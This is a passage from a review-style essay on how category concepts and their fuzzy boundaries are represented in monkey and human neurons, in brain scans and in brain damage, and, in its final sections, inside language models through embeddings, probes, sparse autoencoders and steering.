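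In *Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in ITC and PFC*, Meyers, Freedman and colleagues (2008) reanalysed those recordings, from 443 temporal and 525 prefrontal neurons. For each picture, they averaged the firing pattern of 256 neurons across trials. A program then matched the pattern from a new trial to the average it most resembled. It identified which of the 42 pictures was shown in 17.5 percent of trials using temporal neurons and 5.9 percent using prefrontal neurons, where guessing would give 2.4 percent. During the pause, it identified the picture's category in 67 percent of trials using prefrontal neurons and 57 percent using temporal neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

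Both areas carried some information about category that went beyond looks. Meyers and colleagues checked this by training the program on patterns recorded for some cats and dogs, then testing it on blends of other cats and dogs. The pattern distinguishing cats from dogs also kept changing during a trial, with different small groups of neurons carrying the information at different moments, so it is hard to point to one fixed pattern that stands for CAT, even for two seconds. Someone who believes in mental symbols could reply that the rest of the brain treats these changing patterns as equivalent, much as a reader recognizes the same letter in different typefaces, but the recordings don't test that.

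The temporal cortex still matters for visual categorisation. *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* (2025) cites its research group's earlier finding that removing either of two neighbouring temporal areas made monkeys only mildly worse at this task, but removing both made them severely and lastingly worse.

### Looking without sorting

Monkeys in these experiments had to sort what they saw. In *Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations in Prefrontal and Inferior Temporal Cortices* (2014), McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues tested how much of the boundary depended on sorting. Three monkeys alternated between sorting the cats and dogs and just looking at them. In the looking blocks, they got juice for keeping their eyes on the picture.

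The team measured the boundary by subtracting the change in firing within categories from the change between them, then dividing by the sum of the two. On this index, 0 means no boundary, and 0.2 means that firing changed 1.5 times as much between categories as within them. Prefrontal neurons averaged 0.063 when the monkeys were sorting. When the monkeys were only looking, the average was −0.026, which is not reliably different from 0. One prefrontal neuron scored 0.39 during sorting and −0.09 during looking. Temporal neurons averaged close to 0 in both conditions, although a small boundary appeared late in each picture's presentation when the monkeys were sorting.

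However, a program could still identify the category from activity in either area at better than chance when the monkeys were only looking. This is possible because a neuron whose firing rises steadily from pure cat to pure dog has an index of 0, but its firing rate still predicts well which side of the boundary a picture is on. McKee and colleagues describe the temporal representation as "more graded" and think it does not explicitly mark the boundary.

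This is the best available evidence on what happens without a forced choice, and it counts against a boundary that is always active. Its implications for the monkeys' concepts are less clear. They may have stored the boundary in the connections between neurons, so that it affected firing only when they needed it, or they may have had no boundary outside the task. Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, point out that recordings from heavily trained monkeys leave it unclear whether such signals are part of long-term knowledge or something the animal assigns during the task. Roy, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex activity during flexible categorization*, found that when monkeys divided the same pictures in two ways, different neurons tended to specialise in each division, as one would expect if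 prefrontal cortex represents whatever distinction is useful at the time.

The looking condition was also an imperfect control. The monkeys switched between the two tasks on the same day and had sorted thousands of these pictures. Some may have kept sorting out of habit, in which case the true difference between the conditions is larger than McKee and colleagues measured.

### Blended faces

Researchers can record from single neurons in people only in rare circumstances, mostly when doctors implant electrodes for a week or so to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. The electrodes often reach the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for memory.

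Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2014), in *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked with ten such patients. They looked for neurons that responded to one familiar person but not to another, then blended the two faces and picked three blends of each pair that the patient found ambiguous. Just before showing a blend, they showed one of the original faces for a second or more, which makes people more likely to see the other person in the blend. The patient then said which of the two people it was.

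One neuron in the hippocampus fired at 7.4 pulses per second for the face of the actress Whoopi Goldberg and 3.9 for that of the singer Bob Marley. For the same blends of the two faces, it fired at 7.8 when the patient reported seeing Goldberg and 2.4 when the patient reported Marley. The 62 recordings of this kind included 81 responses to particular faces. On average, the response to a blend was close to the response to the unblended face of the person the patient reported seeing. In statistical tests, the patient's decision explained the difference, and the face shown beforehand did not.

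The neurons did not respond to blends exactly as they did to the original faces. When a patient took a blend for the face the neuron responded to, a program could tell the blend from that original in 19 percent of cases. When the patient took it for the other face, the figure was 24 percent, and chance would give about 5 percent for either. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that blends may have taken more attention, or that the patients sometimes wavered between the two people before answering. Unlike the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, these neurons responded no later to blends than to originals, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that this contrast is hard to interpret.

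A more basic limitation is that a blend of Goldberg and Marley is an unclear picture rather than a true borderline case of Whoopi Goldberg. People treat it as a picture of a particular person. With a bookend, people can see what the object is but doubt whether it counts as furniture. The face experiment shows how neurons behave when the evidence is ambiguous, and they may or may not behave the same way when a concept is vague.

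### Concept cells

Quian Quiroga's group calls neurons like the one for Goldberg "concept cells". *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes them as responding to one person, place or thing in whatever form it appears. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and such cells can also respond to a person's written or spoken name. Another study found that neurons for a particular person became active again when a patient encountered a pronoun referring to that person.

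This looks much like a mental symbol. A written name, a face and the word "she" have nothing in common physically, so a neuron that responds to all three seems to represent the person rather than any form the person takes. According to the same review, the cells also respond to a person in much the same way whichever remembered episode the person is part of. Fodor's theory requires a mental symbol such as JOHN to stay constant in the same way.

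Concept cells often respond to more than one concept. A neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in *Friends*, though not to the rest of the cast. Another responded both to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, an actor in the film *Airplane!* Neurons can acquire such links within hours if a patient repeatedly sees two unrelated things together. A single cell is therefore an unreliable symbol for a concept, though a group of cells with partly overlapping responses might be more reliable.

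Concept cells mostly respond to individuals. Arruda and Quian Quiroga say that a cell for Jennifer Aniston does not encode that she is an actress or a woman. They think that the hippocampus stores arbitrary links from personal experience, while the outer layers of the brain store categories and how they nest. So despite their name, concept cells are not evidence about concepts like FURNITURE, which apply to many things and have borderline cases. Some nearby neurons do respond to whole categories. One responded to houses, landmarks and bridges but not to faces. It also responded to a horse running on grass, perhaps because that is an outdoor scene.

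### Concepts or shared features?

A rival group argues that many neurons in the same region respond to what faces look like. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients across four experiments. In the main experiment, twelve patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities and only had to notice when a picture repeated. Of 1,577 usable neurons, 155 responded selectively to particular celebrities, 53 to one person and 102 to several.

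To find out what the people each neuron responded to had in common, the team used an artificial network trained to recognise faces, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers. They arranged the photographs on a map so that those with similar lists lay close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the faces of all the people the neuron responded to lay in one region of the map, so they tended to share features such as skin tone or eye shape. The position of that region also predicted the neuron's response to new faces, whether or not the patient knew the person.

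This resembles Gärdenfors's proposal that a concept covers a region of a space of qualities, although the regions here describe the responses of neurons, and nobody asked whether they match any concept. A statistical cut-off sets their edges, so a neuron's response may not stop abruptly there.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment showed each picture only once and used a weak test for what counts as a response, so many of the responses could be due to chance. They find the regions arbitrary and convoluted, with strong responses outside them and weak ones inside. They also note that neurons for individual people responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing and more typical of memory. Finally, people who look alike may also be connected in a patient's mind, which would produce the same regions.

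The objection about accidental responses has some merit. By chance, the team's main test would pick out about 5 percent of the 1,577 neurons, or 79, which is half the number it found. But showing each picture only once matters less than it seems, because there were ten pictures of each person. It is also not obvious why neurons picked out by accident would respond to people who look alike, so the objection casts more doubt on the number of selective neurons than on the pattern among them.

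To test whether association could explain the responses, Cao and colleagues asked some patients how strongly they associated the celebrities with one another. Among 62 neurons that responded to several people, the responses of 16 were related to looks alone, 6 to association alone, 21 to both, and 19 to neither. The experiment can't separate the two explanations for the 21 neurons related to both, but association can't easily explain the 16 related to looks alone unless the ratings missed important connections.

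The same research group has extended the idea from faces to objects in general. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (2025) reports that neurons respond to objects whose visual features fall within a particular region of a feature space, and argues that this explains why some neurons seem to respond to whole categories. If so, a neuron that seems to represent ANIMAL may respond only to the features that most animals share.

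But in a later study, members of that group found evidence that neurons respond to meaning as well. Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, recorded 1,770 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 patients, who looked at photographs of objects and again only had to notice repeats. For each pair of photographs, the researchers compared the difference in a neuron's responses with the difference in the objects' meanings, as measured by a language model. The two matched for 12 neurons in one set of photographs, about 10 percent of those tested, and for 5 neurons in another set, about 9 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

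These are small numbers, and the balance between looks and meaning depended on the method. The team also recorded from larger patches of tissue, each containing many neurons. When they compared pairs of pictures, responses in patches of the medial temporal lobe matched meaning more often than expected by chance. When they predicted each patch's response directly from the features, 18 percent of patches followed visual features and 13 percent followed meaning. The region probably contains both kinds of neuron. Cao and colleagues suggest that neurons for shared features are an intermediate step between seeing a face and knowing who it is, which would make the two findings compatible.

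The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on fuzzy boundaries, because neither group tested how the neurons responded to borderline members of a category. A neuron tied to visual features would respond somewhat to things with some of those features, while a neuron tied to a person's identity might respond fully or not at all.

### What a recording without forced choice would have to show

A better test would use a familiar category that nobody had trained the participants to divide. Patients could look at clear pictures of chairs, cucumbers and bookends while watching only for repeats, as Cao's and Wang's patients did. Afterwards, the researchers could ask them twice whether each item was furniture, allowing "unclear" as an answer.

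Telling graded membership apart from a sharp boundary that moves between trials would require data from individual trials, because both could produce the same average. Suppose a neuron fires about 40 times a second for chairs and 10 for cucumbers, and averages 25 for bookends. If bookends are furniture to an intermediate degree, the neuron should fire about 25 times a second on most trials, usually between 20 and 30 given the normal variation in firing. If the patient applies a sharp boundary that moves, the neuron should fire about 40 times a second on half of the trials and about 10 on the other half.

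A single neuron may be unrepresentative, so researchers would need to record many at once. Meyers and McKee and their colleagues instead combined single-neuron recordings from different days. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much information an area carries, but it can't show whether the neurons all switched together on a particular trial.

An intermediate response to bookends could reflect low typicality or visual resemblance to furniture rather than partial membership in the category. Low typicality might be the explanation if neurons also responded half as strongly to penguins as to robins, since penguins are clearly birds. Using the written word "bookend" as well as a picture would help test whether the response depends on visual resemblance, since concept cells respond to names as well as to faces.

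Intermediate responses on individual trials that met these conditions would be strong evidence that people represent membership as graded even when nobody asks them to decide. If the trials instead fell into two distinct kinds, that would suggest a sharp boundary that moves between trials. If no signal about furniture appeared until someone asked the question, the boundary would probably arise from the decision, as McKee's results suggest it did when monkeys categorized cats. None of these outcomes would rule out symbols, since a discrete symbol could give access to graded information stored elsewhere in the brain.

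Researchers have used brain scans to look for signs of prototypes and exemplars, but scans cannot replace this experiment in the medial temporal lobe. A scan adds together the activity of many neurons, and neighbouring neurons there usually respond to unrelated things.

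## Brain imaging and brain damage

Recording from single neurons in a person requires surgery, but functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can follow activity across the whole brain of a healthy volunteer. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after nearby neurons become more active. Each measurement covers a small cube of tissue, called a voxel, that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers who study categories have mostly used scans to decide between prototype and exemplar models, because people's answers often fit both. Fewer have looked for category boundaries.

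### From a fitted model to a scan

In the experiment with rockets from two planets, participants trained on rocket 2222, which came from planet B, but not on rocket 1111. Suppose that a person pays equal attention to all four parts and that each unit of distance cuts similarity to a quarter. The prototype and exemplar models then both predict that the person will assign 1111 to planet A, and 2222 to planet B, about 90 percent of the time, so we can't tell from the person's answers for these two rockets which model is right.

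The prototype and exemplar models give different values for how closely each rocket resembles what the person has stored. Researchers measure this resemblance, called the representational match, by adding an item's similarity to category A to its similarity to category B. Under the prototype model, the match is 0.21 for rocket 1111 and 0.20 for rocket 2222. Under the exemplar model, it is 1.21 for 1111 and 1.50 for 2222, because 2222 is identical to one of the stored rockets. The models use different scales, so only the differences between rockets matter. If activity in a brain region follows the match, it should differ clearly between these two rockets in someone who stores examples, but hardly at all in someone who stores prototypes.

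A real scan involves many more trials, and researchers proceed in three steps:

1. Fit each model to one person's answers. This sets how much attention the person pays to each feature and how fast similarity falls with distance.
2. Use those settings to calculate the match on every trial, once for each model.
3. Check which of the two series of numbers the person's brain activity follows more closely, allowing for the delay in the blood's response.

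### Exemplars, prototypes or both

Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, did this with 20 people. As in the rocket experiment, there were nine objects to learn and seven new ones. People learned the categories outside the scanner, then sorted each of the sixteen objects 18 times inside it, without feedback. The two models fitted the answers equally well for all but one person.

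The team then trained a program to estimate the match from the pattern of activity across the whole brain, and tested it on trials left out of training. Its estimates correlated with the exemplar model's match at 0.67 on average and with the prototype model's at 0.46. The exemplar model fitted the brain activity better in 13 people and the prototype model in one. Neither model was clearly better in the other six.

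The exemplar model's match varies more from item to item, so the method might have favoured it regardless of which model the brain followed. To check, Mack and colleagues simulated scans in which 5 percent of 5,000 voxels followed one model, either exemplar or prototype, and the rest were noise. The method picked the right model in both cases.

There are still two reasons not to generalise from this result. First, the categories had no good summary, which makes prototypes less useful, as with the rockets. Second, the exemplar match tends to be highest for objects that people have studied, as it is for rocket 2222. A brain that merely responded differently to familiar objects would therefore seem to follow the exemplar model, even if the person sorted the objects in some other way.

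Mack and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems, here a model and a patch of brain, treat the same pairs of items as alike. Objects that matched on the features a person paid most attention to evoked similar activity in the lateral occipital cortex, which helps people recognise objects by shape, and in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex. In the primary visual cortex, activity followed physical resemblance. Learning a category therefore seems to go with a change in which objects the brain treats as similar, and both models allow for this through their attention weights.

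Bowman and colleagues designed their experiment to encourage both kinds of representation. Their cartoon animals had eight features with two forms each, such as a short or long neck. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in only two features, which favours prototypes. But participants studied the animals with their species names instead of guessing and being corrected, and studying this way tends to help people remember individual animals. They alternated between studying and being tested, and then took a longer final test.

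During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and in the front of the hippocampus tracked the prototype match. The inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, and the lateral parietal cortex tracked the exemplar match. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained. Bowman and colleagues suggest that memories of individual animals faded after people stopped studying them, or that people told to expect a final test relied on their strongest representation.

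Some of these signals were weak. During learning, the prototype signal in the two prototype areas was reliably above zero but not reliably stronger than the exemplar signal. By the final test, it was reliably stronger only in the hippocampus. The journal's reviewers of Bowman and colleagues' paper at first doubted the evidence for exemplars, which was absent from the final test and from most people's answers. They also asked whether the two models' predictions overlapped too much to separate. The absolute correlation between the predictions averaged about 0.3, which is low enough to tell the models apart in most people.

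If the result holds up, people can keep both a summary and a set of memories and use whichever suits the occasion, as in the account of a concept as a diverse store of information. Later experiments support the existence of both but give conflicting results about where in the brain they are.

Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, scanned 62 people who had learned to tell distorted versions of one dot pattern from unrelated patterns. Based on their answers, 12 appeared to rely on a prototype and 20 on exemplars, while 30 showed no clear preference. Brain activity showed both kinds of signal in 29 people. The hippocampus showed exemplar signals, but there was evidence against prototype signals both there and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

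Warren, Baumert and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning*, also found prototype and exemplar signals in visual areas. Some of their data are the same as Blank and Bayer's, so this is not an independent replication. In their study, a model mixing the two strategies fitted people's answers best. People relied on both about equally at the start of training and gradually relied less on the prototype, the opposite of what happened with the cartoon animals.

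Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, adapted the cartoon-animal task for autistic teenagers and scanned them twice, nine months apart. The prototype model clearly fitted best for 41 of the 50 teenagers with usable answers in the first session, and for 30 of 42 in the second, although some theories of autism predict that autistic people focus on details and so should rely on remembered examples. The prototype signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex appeared again, and Bowman and Zeithamova (2026), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex supports prototype representations in healthy older adults*, report it in older people too. The hippocampal signals did not reach significance, and Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects autism, age or chance because they had no comparison group of non-autistic teenagers.

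| Study | What people sorted | Prototype signals | Exemplar signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mack and colleagues | Two categories with no good summary | None reported | Lateral occipital, parietal and inferior frontal cortex |
| Bowman and colleagues, during learning | Two species of cartoon animal | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, front of hippocampus | Inferior frontal and lateral parietal cortex |
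| Blank and Bayer | Dot patterns in or out of one category | Visual and parietal areas | Visual and parietal areas, hippocampus |
| Chen and colleagues | Two families of cartoon animal | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, parietal and lateral occipital cortex, frontal pole | Cuneus, a visual area |

The most repeatable finding is the prototype signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It comes from experiments with cartoon animals, and the same researcher, Dagmar Zeithamova, worked on all of them, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable. The parietal cortex has shown exemplar signals in some experiments and prototype signals in others, which makes it hard to link to either model.

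Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. Someone sorting cartoon animals can attend to separate features and must choose between two categories, whereas someone judging dot patterns sees no obvious features and decides only whether each pattern belongs to a single category. Exceptions also matter. In *How your brain learns penguins are birds* (Heinen, Lech and colleagues, 2025), people learned categories that included exceptions, much as bats are mammals despite looking like birds. The two models predicted their answers equally well at first, but the exemplar model did better later.

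### Boundaries in the hippocampus

In both kinds of model, the boundary between two categories lies where an item is equally similar to each, and the mind doesn't need to represent it separately. Some researchers think the hippocampus does represent it, much as it represents the walls of a room.

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. If researchers stretch a rat's box in one direction, the area where such a cell fires often stretches with it. *Category boundaries modulate memory in a place-cell-like manner* (Theves, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier brain-scanning experiments that suggest a parallel with categories. In one, hippocampal activity varied with an item's distance from the category boundary while people sorted the items. In the other, it varied with this distance while people only looked at objects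 they had learned to associate with the items. Items near a boundary are harder to sort, but this difficulty alone does not explain the signal in the second experiment.

This kind of signal changes gradually with distance from the boundary, even though the experimenters defined the boundary exactly. A smooth brain signal therefore doesn't show that a category has a fuzzy edge, just as ratings of even numbers don't show that some are more even than others.

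In their own experiment, which involved no brain scanning, Theves and colleagues tested whether moving a category boundary distorts people's memory of the category's members. Forty-six people learned to sort grey squares containing red dots and purple stripes. A square belonged to category A if its numbers of dots and stripes both fell within a middle range. People also learned to associate five members of the category with everyday objects, and practised recreating each square by adding or removing dots and stripes. The experimenters then widened the range for either dots or stripes, had people learn the new boundary, and asked them to recreate the five squares again.

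People's memories of the five squares had shifted, mostly along the widened dimension, although the squares themselves had not changed. The experimenters had widened the range equally at both ends, so the average member of the category stayed the same. If people had stored only this average, their memories should not have moved outwards. The shifts might instead come from the many new members that people had just seen, or from the boundary itself.

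To test the second idea, the team simulated 80 cells that each fire at a preferred distance and direction from a wall. They predicted that people would choose the point where the cells' activity was most similar to what it had been for the original square. This model predicted people's errors better than models in which each remembered location kept either its distance from the nearest boundaries or its relative position between them. The advantage held for four of the five objects. People also had more room for error along the widened dimension, because answers had to fall inside category A, but the result held when the team removed the few answers that people had been told to correct.

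These experiments are good evidence that people can use a sharp boundary as a landmark soon after learning it. Theves and colleagues say they studied how concepts form, not how people store them long term. Nobody has shown that the hippocampus represents a boundary around an everyday concept like FURNITURE, and if that boundary is fuzzy, it is unclear what a cell tuned to the distance from it would respond to.

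### When frontal cortex carries the category

In monkeys, the prefrontal signal for cats and dogs depended on whether the animals were sorting. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* (Shao, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports a related effect in people. In the first experiment, 24 people held the tilt of a visual pattern in memory for several seconds. On some trials they had to remember the tilt precisely, and on others they had to say which of two categories it belonged to. Two rules for dividing the tilts alternated between blocks of trials. The second experiment, also with 24 people, used only one rule.

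A program that identifies the category from a brain scan may only be detecting the tilt, because similar tilts usually belong to the same category and produce similar activity. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the program to recognise a second division of the same tilts, which had a different boundary and was not in use. Similarity between tilts should help the program equally with both divisions, so the team isolated the effect of the category itself by subtracting the program's accuracy on the unused division from its accuracy on the one in use.

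With two alternating rules, no reliable category signal remained in any of the three areas tested, in the visual, parietal and frontal cortex, but with one fixed rule, a category signal appeared in all three. The frontal area held more information about the exact tilt when people had to categorise it than when they only had to remember it. In the first experiment, people whose frontal area held this information more strongly also categorised better. It seems that when people expect the boundary to move, the brain keeps the exact tilt and applies the boundary late, whereas with a stable boundary it can store the category early.

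Everyday concepts may resemble either case. If people's standard for "tall" shifts between basketball players and jockeys, it makes sense for them to remember the height and apply the word only when they need it. But people have also had decades of practice with categories like "furniture". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Categorical Representations in Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, followed learning over three days and found that category signals developed with practice.

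In Shao's first experiment, too, an exact rule produced answers with fuzzy boundaries. When participants reported where the boundaries were, they were off by about 9 degrees on average, and they were slower and less accurate with tilts near a boundary.

### Learning categories without remembering the examples

Brain scans show which activity accompanies sorting things into categories, but not whether sorting depends on it. Studying people with brain damage can help answer that. If people classify things by comparing them with remembered examples, someone who can't form new memories should be unable to learn a new category.

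In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested whether patients with amnesia could learn a new category. The patients looked at 40 distortions of a dot pattern, and were told only afterwards that these all belonged to one category. They then sorted new patterns into members and non-members about as well as healthy people did. But when the patients saw a few patterns several times each and were later asked which ones they had seen, they did much worse than healthy people. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has one system for remembering particular items and another for learning what a category's members have in common.

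Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that a single store of examples could produce the same results if amnesia makes memories less precise. Recognising a particular pattern requires fine distinctions, while telling members from non-members requires only coarse ones. Suppose that each unit of distance between patterns cuts similarity to a quarter in healthy people but only to two thirds in patients. For a healthy person, a memory matches its own pattern 4 times as well as it matches a pattern one unit away. For a patient, it matches only 1.5 times as well, which makes recognition difficult. But for the healthy person, a member one unit from the memory matches it 64 times as well as a non-member four units away. For the patient, the member still matches more than 3 times as well, which is enough to sort by. Nosofsky and Zaki fitted the exemplar model to the results by assuming that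 patients' memories were less precise. They also found a similar split between recognition and sorting in healthy students whom they tested after a week's delay.

This reply does not easily explain the case of E.P., a patient who had lost almost all ability to form new memories. Squire and Knowlton reported in 1995 that E.P. sorted dot patterns normally but could only guess which patterns he had seen, even after looking at a single one 40 times. If he had stored blurred examples, he should have retained some trace of that pattern.

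But E.P. may not have needed any memory of the training. In 1999 Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery told students, falsely, that patterns had flashed by too quickly for them to notice, and then asked them to pick out the members of the category. The students did well above chance, although they had seen no patterns. Members resemble one another in these tests and non-members don't, so an attentive person can work out the category during the test. Intact sorting in amnesia is therefore much weaker evidence for a separate category system than it first seemed, and we can learn little from it about whether that system would store prototypes.

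The evidence is also specific to one kind of task. According to Blank and Bayer, patients with damage to the hippocampus learn single categories of dot patterns relatively well, but two-category tasks with clearly distinct features are thought to depend more on conscious memory. They also found exemplar signals in the hippocampus while healthy people sorted dot patterns. If patients can do this task without the hippocampus, the signal there probably accompanies sorting but isn't necessary for it, and the same may be true of other signals in the table.

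### Losing the unusual members first

Semantic dementia is almost the opposite of amnesia. The disease destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes, and patients gradually forget what words mean and what objects are, although they remember recent events fairly well. It affects concepts that people learned long before they fell ill, so studying it can reveal things about everyday categories that experiments with cartoon animals can't.

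Matthew Lambon Ralph, Karalyn Patterson and their colleagues have found that patients keep their knowledge of typical members of a category longest. Patients can often name a horse when they can no longer name a zebra, and they may call the zebra a horse. In a 2003 experiment by Sasha Bozeat and members of this group, patients looked at drawings and then reproduced them from memory. They tended to leave out an animal's unusual features and add ones that most animals have; one patient, for example, drew a duck with four legs.

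In 2010, Lambon Ralph and colleagues asked patients to pick out the members of a concept from sets that also contained look-alikes. The patients left out atypical members and included look-alikes. For birds, this would mean rejecting an emu and accepting a butterfly.

Mistakes in both directions are hard to explain if the disease erases conditions from a stored definition. Removing a condition can only make a category larger, so it might explain why a patient counts a butterfly as a bird, but not why the patient excludes an emu. A defender of definitions can answer that the patient still has the definition of a bird but has forgotten that emus have feathers. A concept based on similarity would explain the results more simply. If each item is a point in a space and damage shifts the points at random, those near the edge of a category will cross it first, in either direction, while those near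 the centre will stay inside. Timothy Rogers, Lambon Ralph and others showed in 2004 that an artificial network linking pictures to words through a shared layer of units loses knowledge in a similar order when some of its connections are removed.

Unfamiliarity could explain part of the pattern, because people see fewer emus than robins and these patients generally do better with familiar things. It is a less convincing explanation of why patients accept look-alikes.

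The symbol claim is harder to test this way. If the disease destroyed the symbol BIRD, a patient should lose the whole category at once, which isn't what happens. But a patient could keep the symbol while gradually losing the ability to recognise birds, as Fodor's combination of an undefined symbol and a separate prototype would allow. The results also don't show that BIRD has a fuzzy boundary, since healthy people have no doubt that an emu is a bird. To study boundaries, researchers could test whether patients still hesitate over borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, or now confidently reject them.

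### What the scans leave out

None of the scan experiments above included an everyday concept with borderline cases. The experimenters invented the categories and decided which answers were correct. Bowman's and Chen's teams left out every animal that shared four features with each prototype, which were the only real borderline cases their design could produce. Freedman's team similarly left out half-cat, half-dog pictures when recording from monkeys.

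Even if a brain imaging study includes borderline cases of furniture, such as bookends, averaging across neurons can make all-or-none responses look graded, just as averaging over trials can. If half of the neurons in a voxel respond fully to a bookend and the other half do not respond, the scan gives the same reading as if all of them had responded at half strength. Patterns across many voxels can sometimes reveal more, but only if neurons with different preferences are unevenly spread across the voxels.

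Another limitation is that the four experiments in the table above compared only similarity to a prototype with similarity to examples. None tested a model built from rules, such as RULEX or Goodman's mixture of exact rules, so scan results that favour exemplars over prototypes don't show whether a rule model would have done better than both. Testing a rule model this way would require a quantity that it predicts will vary from trial to trial, as the match does for prototypes and exemplars. For a rule with exceptions, one candidate is the extra step of retrieving an exception from memory. Nobody has written down rules for FURNITURE, so researchers would first have to find some.

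## How concepts are encoded inside AI systems

Researchers who study an artificial network can read every number inside it as often as they like, and can change any of them to see how the output changes, whereas neuroscientists record from a few of a brain's neurons at a time, or from a blurred average of many. The difficulty with artificial networks is working out what the numbers mean. Most researchers are also limited to models whose developers publish the numbers, which rules out the leading commercial systems.

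### From a word to a vector and back

A language model starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, has about 256,000 tokens. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token, so "bat" starts out as the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about baseball.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds information from other tokens in the text and then transforms the result, so the vector for "bat" gradually comes to reflect the sentence it is in.

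After the last layer, the model gives every token on the list a score. The score is the dot product of the vector at the end of the text and a second vector stored for that token, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The model turns the scores into probabilities by calculating exp(score) for each token and dividing by the total for all tokens. Suppose the text asks whether a bookend is furniture, and only "yes" and "no" have scores high enough to matter, 1.2 and 0.8. Then "yes" gets a probability of 0.60 and "no" gets 0.40.

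A yes-or-no answer appears only in the next step, when a program picks one token. If it always picks the most probable token, the answer for the bookend is always "yes", as it is for a chair. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer for the bookend is "yes" six times in ten. Either way, each answer is all-or-none although the quantity behind it is graded. The same may have been true of the monkeys that had to sort pictures lying exactly between two categories.

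The vector for a word also depends on the context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then measured how each word's vector moved between the neutral sentence and the others. The same context moved different words in largely different directions. In the 23 models they tested, the main direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in movement, whereas it would have accounted for nearly all of it if a context shifted every word in the same way. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

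No single point in the space therefore stands for a concept in these models, which complicates the proposal by Piantadosi and colleagues that a concept is a vector. A fuzzy concept's boundary measured in one context may lie elsewhere in another, just as people's standard for "tall" changes with context. The relations between concepts were more stable, and the pattern of movements in one model predicted the movements in another better than chance.

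### Finding a concept among the numbers

The simplest way to look for a concept in a network is to train a probe, a small program that reads the network's vectors. To find FURNITURE, a researcher collects the vectors for many words, labels each word as furniture or not, and trains the probe to weight each position in the vector so that the weighted sum is high for furniture and low for everything else. The weights define a direction in the vector space, and the sum measures how far a word lies along it. The researcher then checks whether the probe works on new words.

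The researcher's labels determine where a probe draws its cut-off. A probe trained to tell chairs from cucumbers will put a cut-off somewhere between them even if nothing in the network changes abruptly there. It may also pick up information that the network never uses. A program was able to read the category from the monkeys' neurons even when the animals were only looking at the pictures and the neurons showed no boundary.

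A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each of the original network's vectors as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that make a particular dictionary entry most active and give it a name, such as "legal language". Dictionary entries are useful because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Each entry is either inactive or active to some degree, so it has an edge where it switches on. But that edge comes from training the autoencoder to use few entries, so it is not good evidence of a boundary in the original network.

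Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by adding it to the vector partway through the computation and observing the output, a method called steering. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. These representations followed the emotional tone of the conversation and influenced what the model wrote. The team does not claim that the model feels anything. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which also looked for the mechanisms behind emotional expression, used input texts without emotion words so that such words could not explain differences inside the model.

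Emotion concepts have fuzzy boundaries, and it is often unclear where irritation becomes anger. Directions can represent this easily, because a vector can lie fairly far along both the irritation and anger directions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the representations in Claude are uniform and discrete, whereas the brain activity that goes with a human emotion varies a good deal. This contrast may come partly from the methods, because computing one direction for each emotion word produces one fixed direction per word, however much the underlying activity varies. Hu's results suggest that this activity does vary with context.

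### Categories as shapes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) required that adding a direction for ANIMAL to the model's final vector make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different kinds of animal. A direction that changed those odds would represent a mixture of ANIMAL and something more specific.

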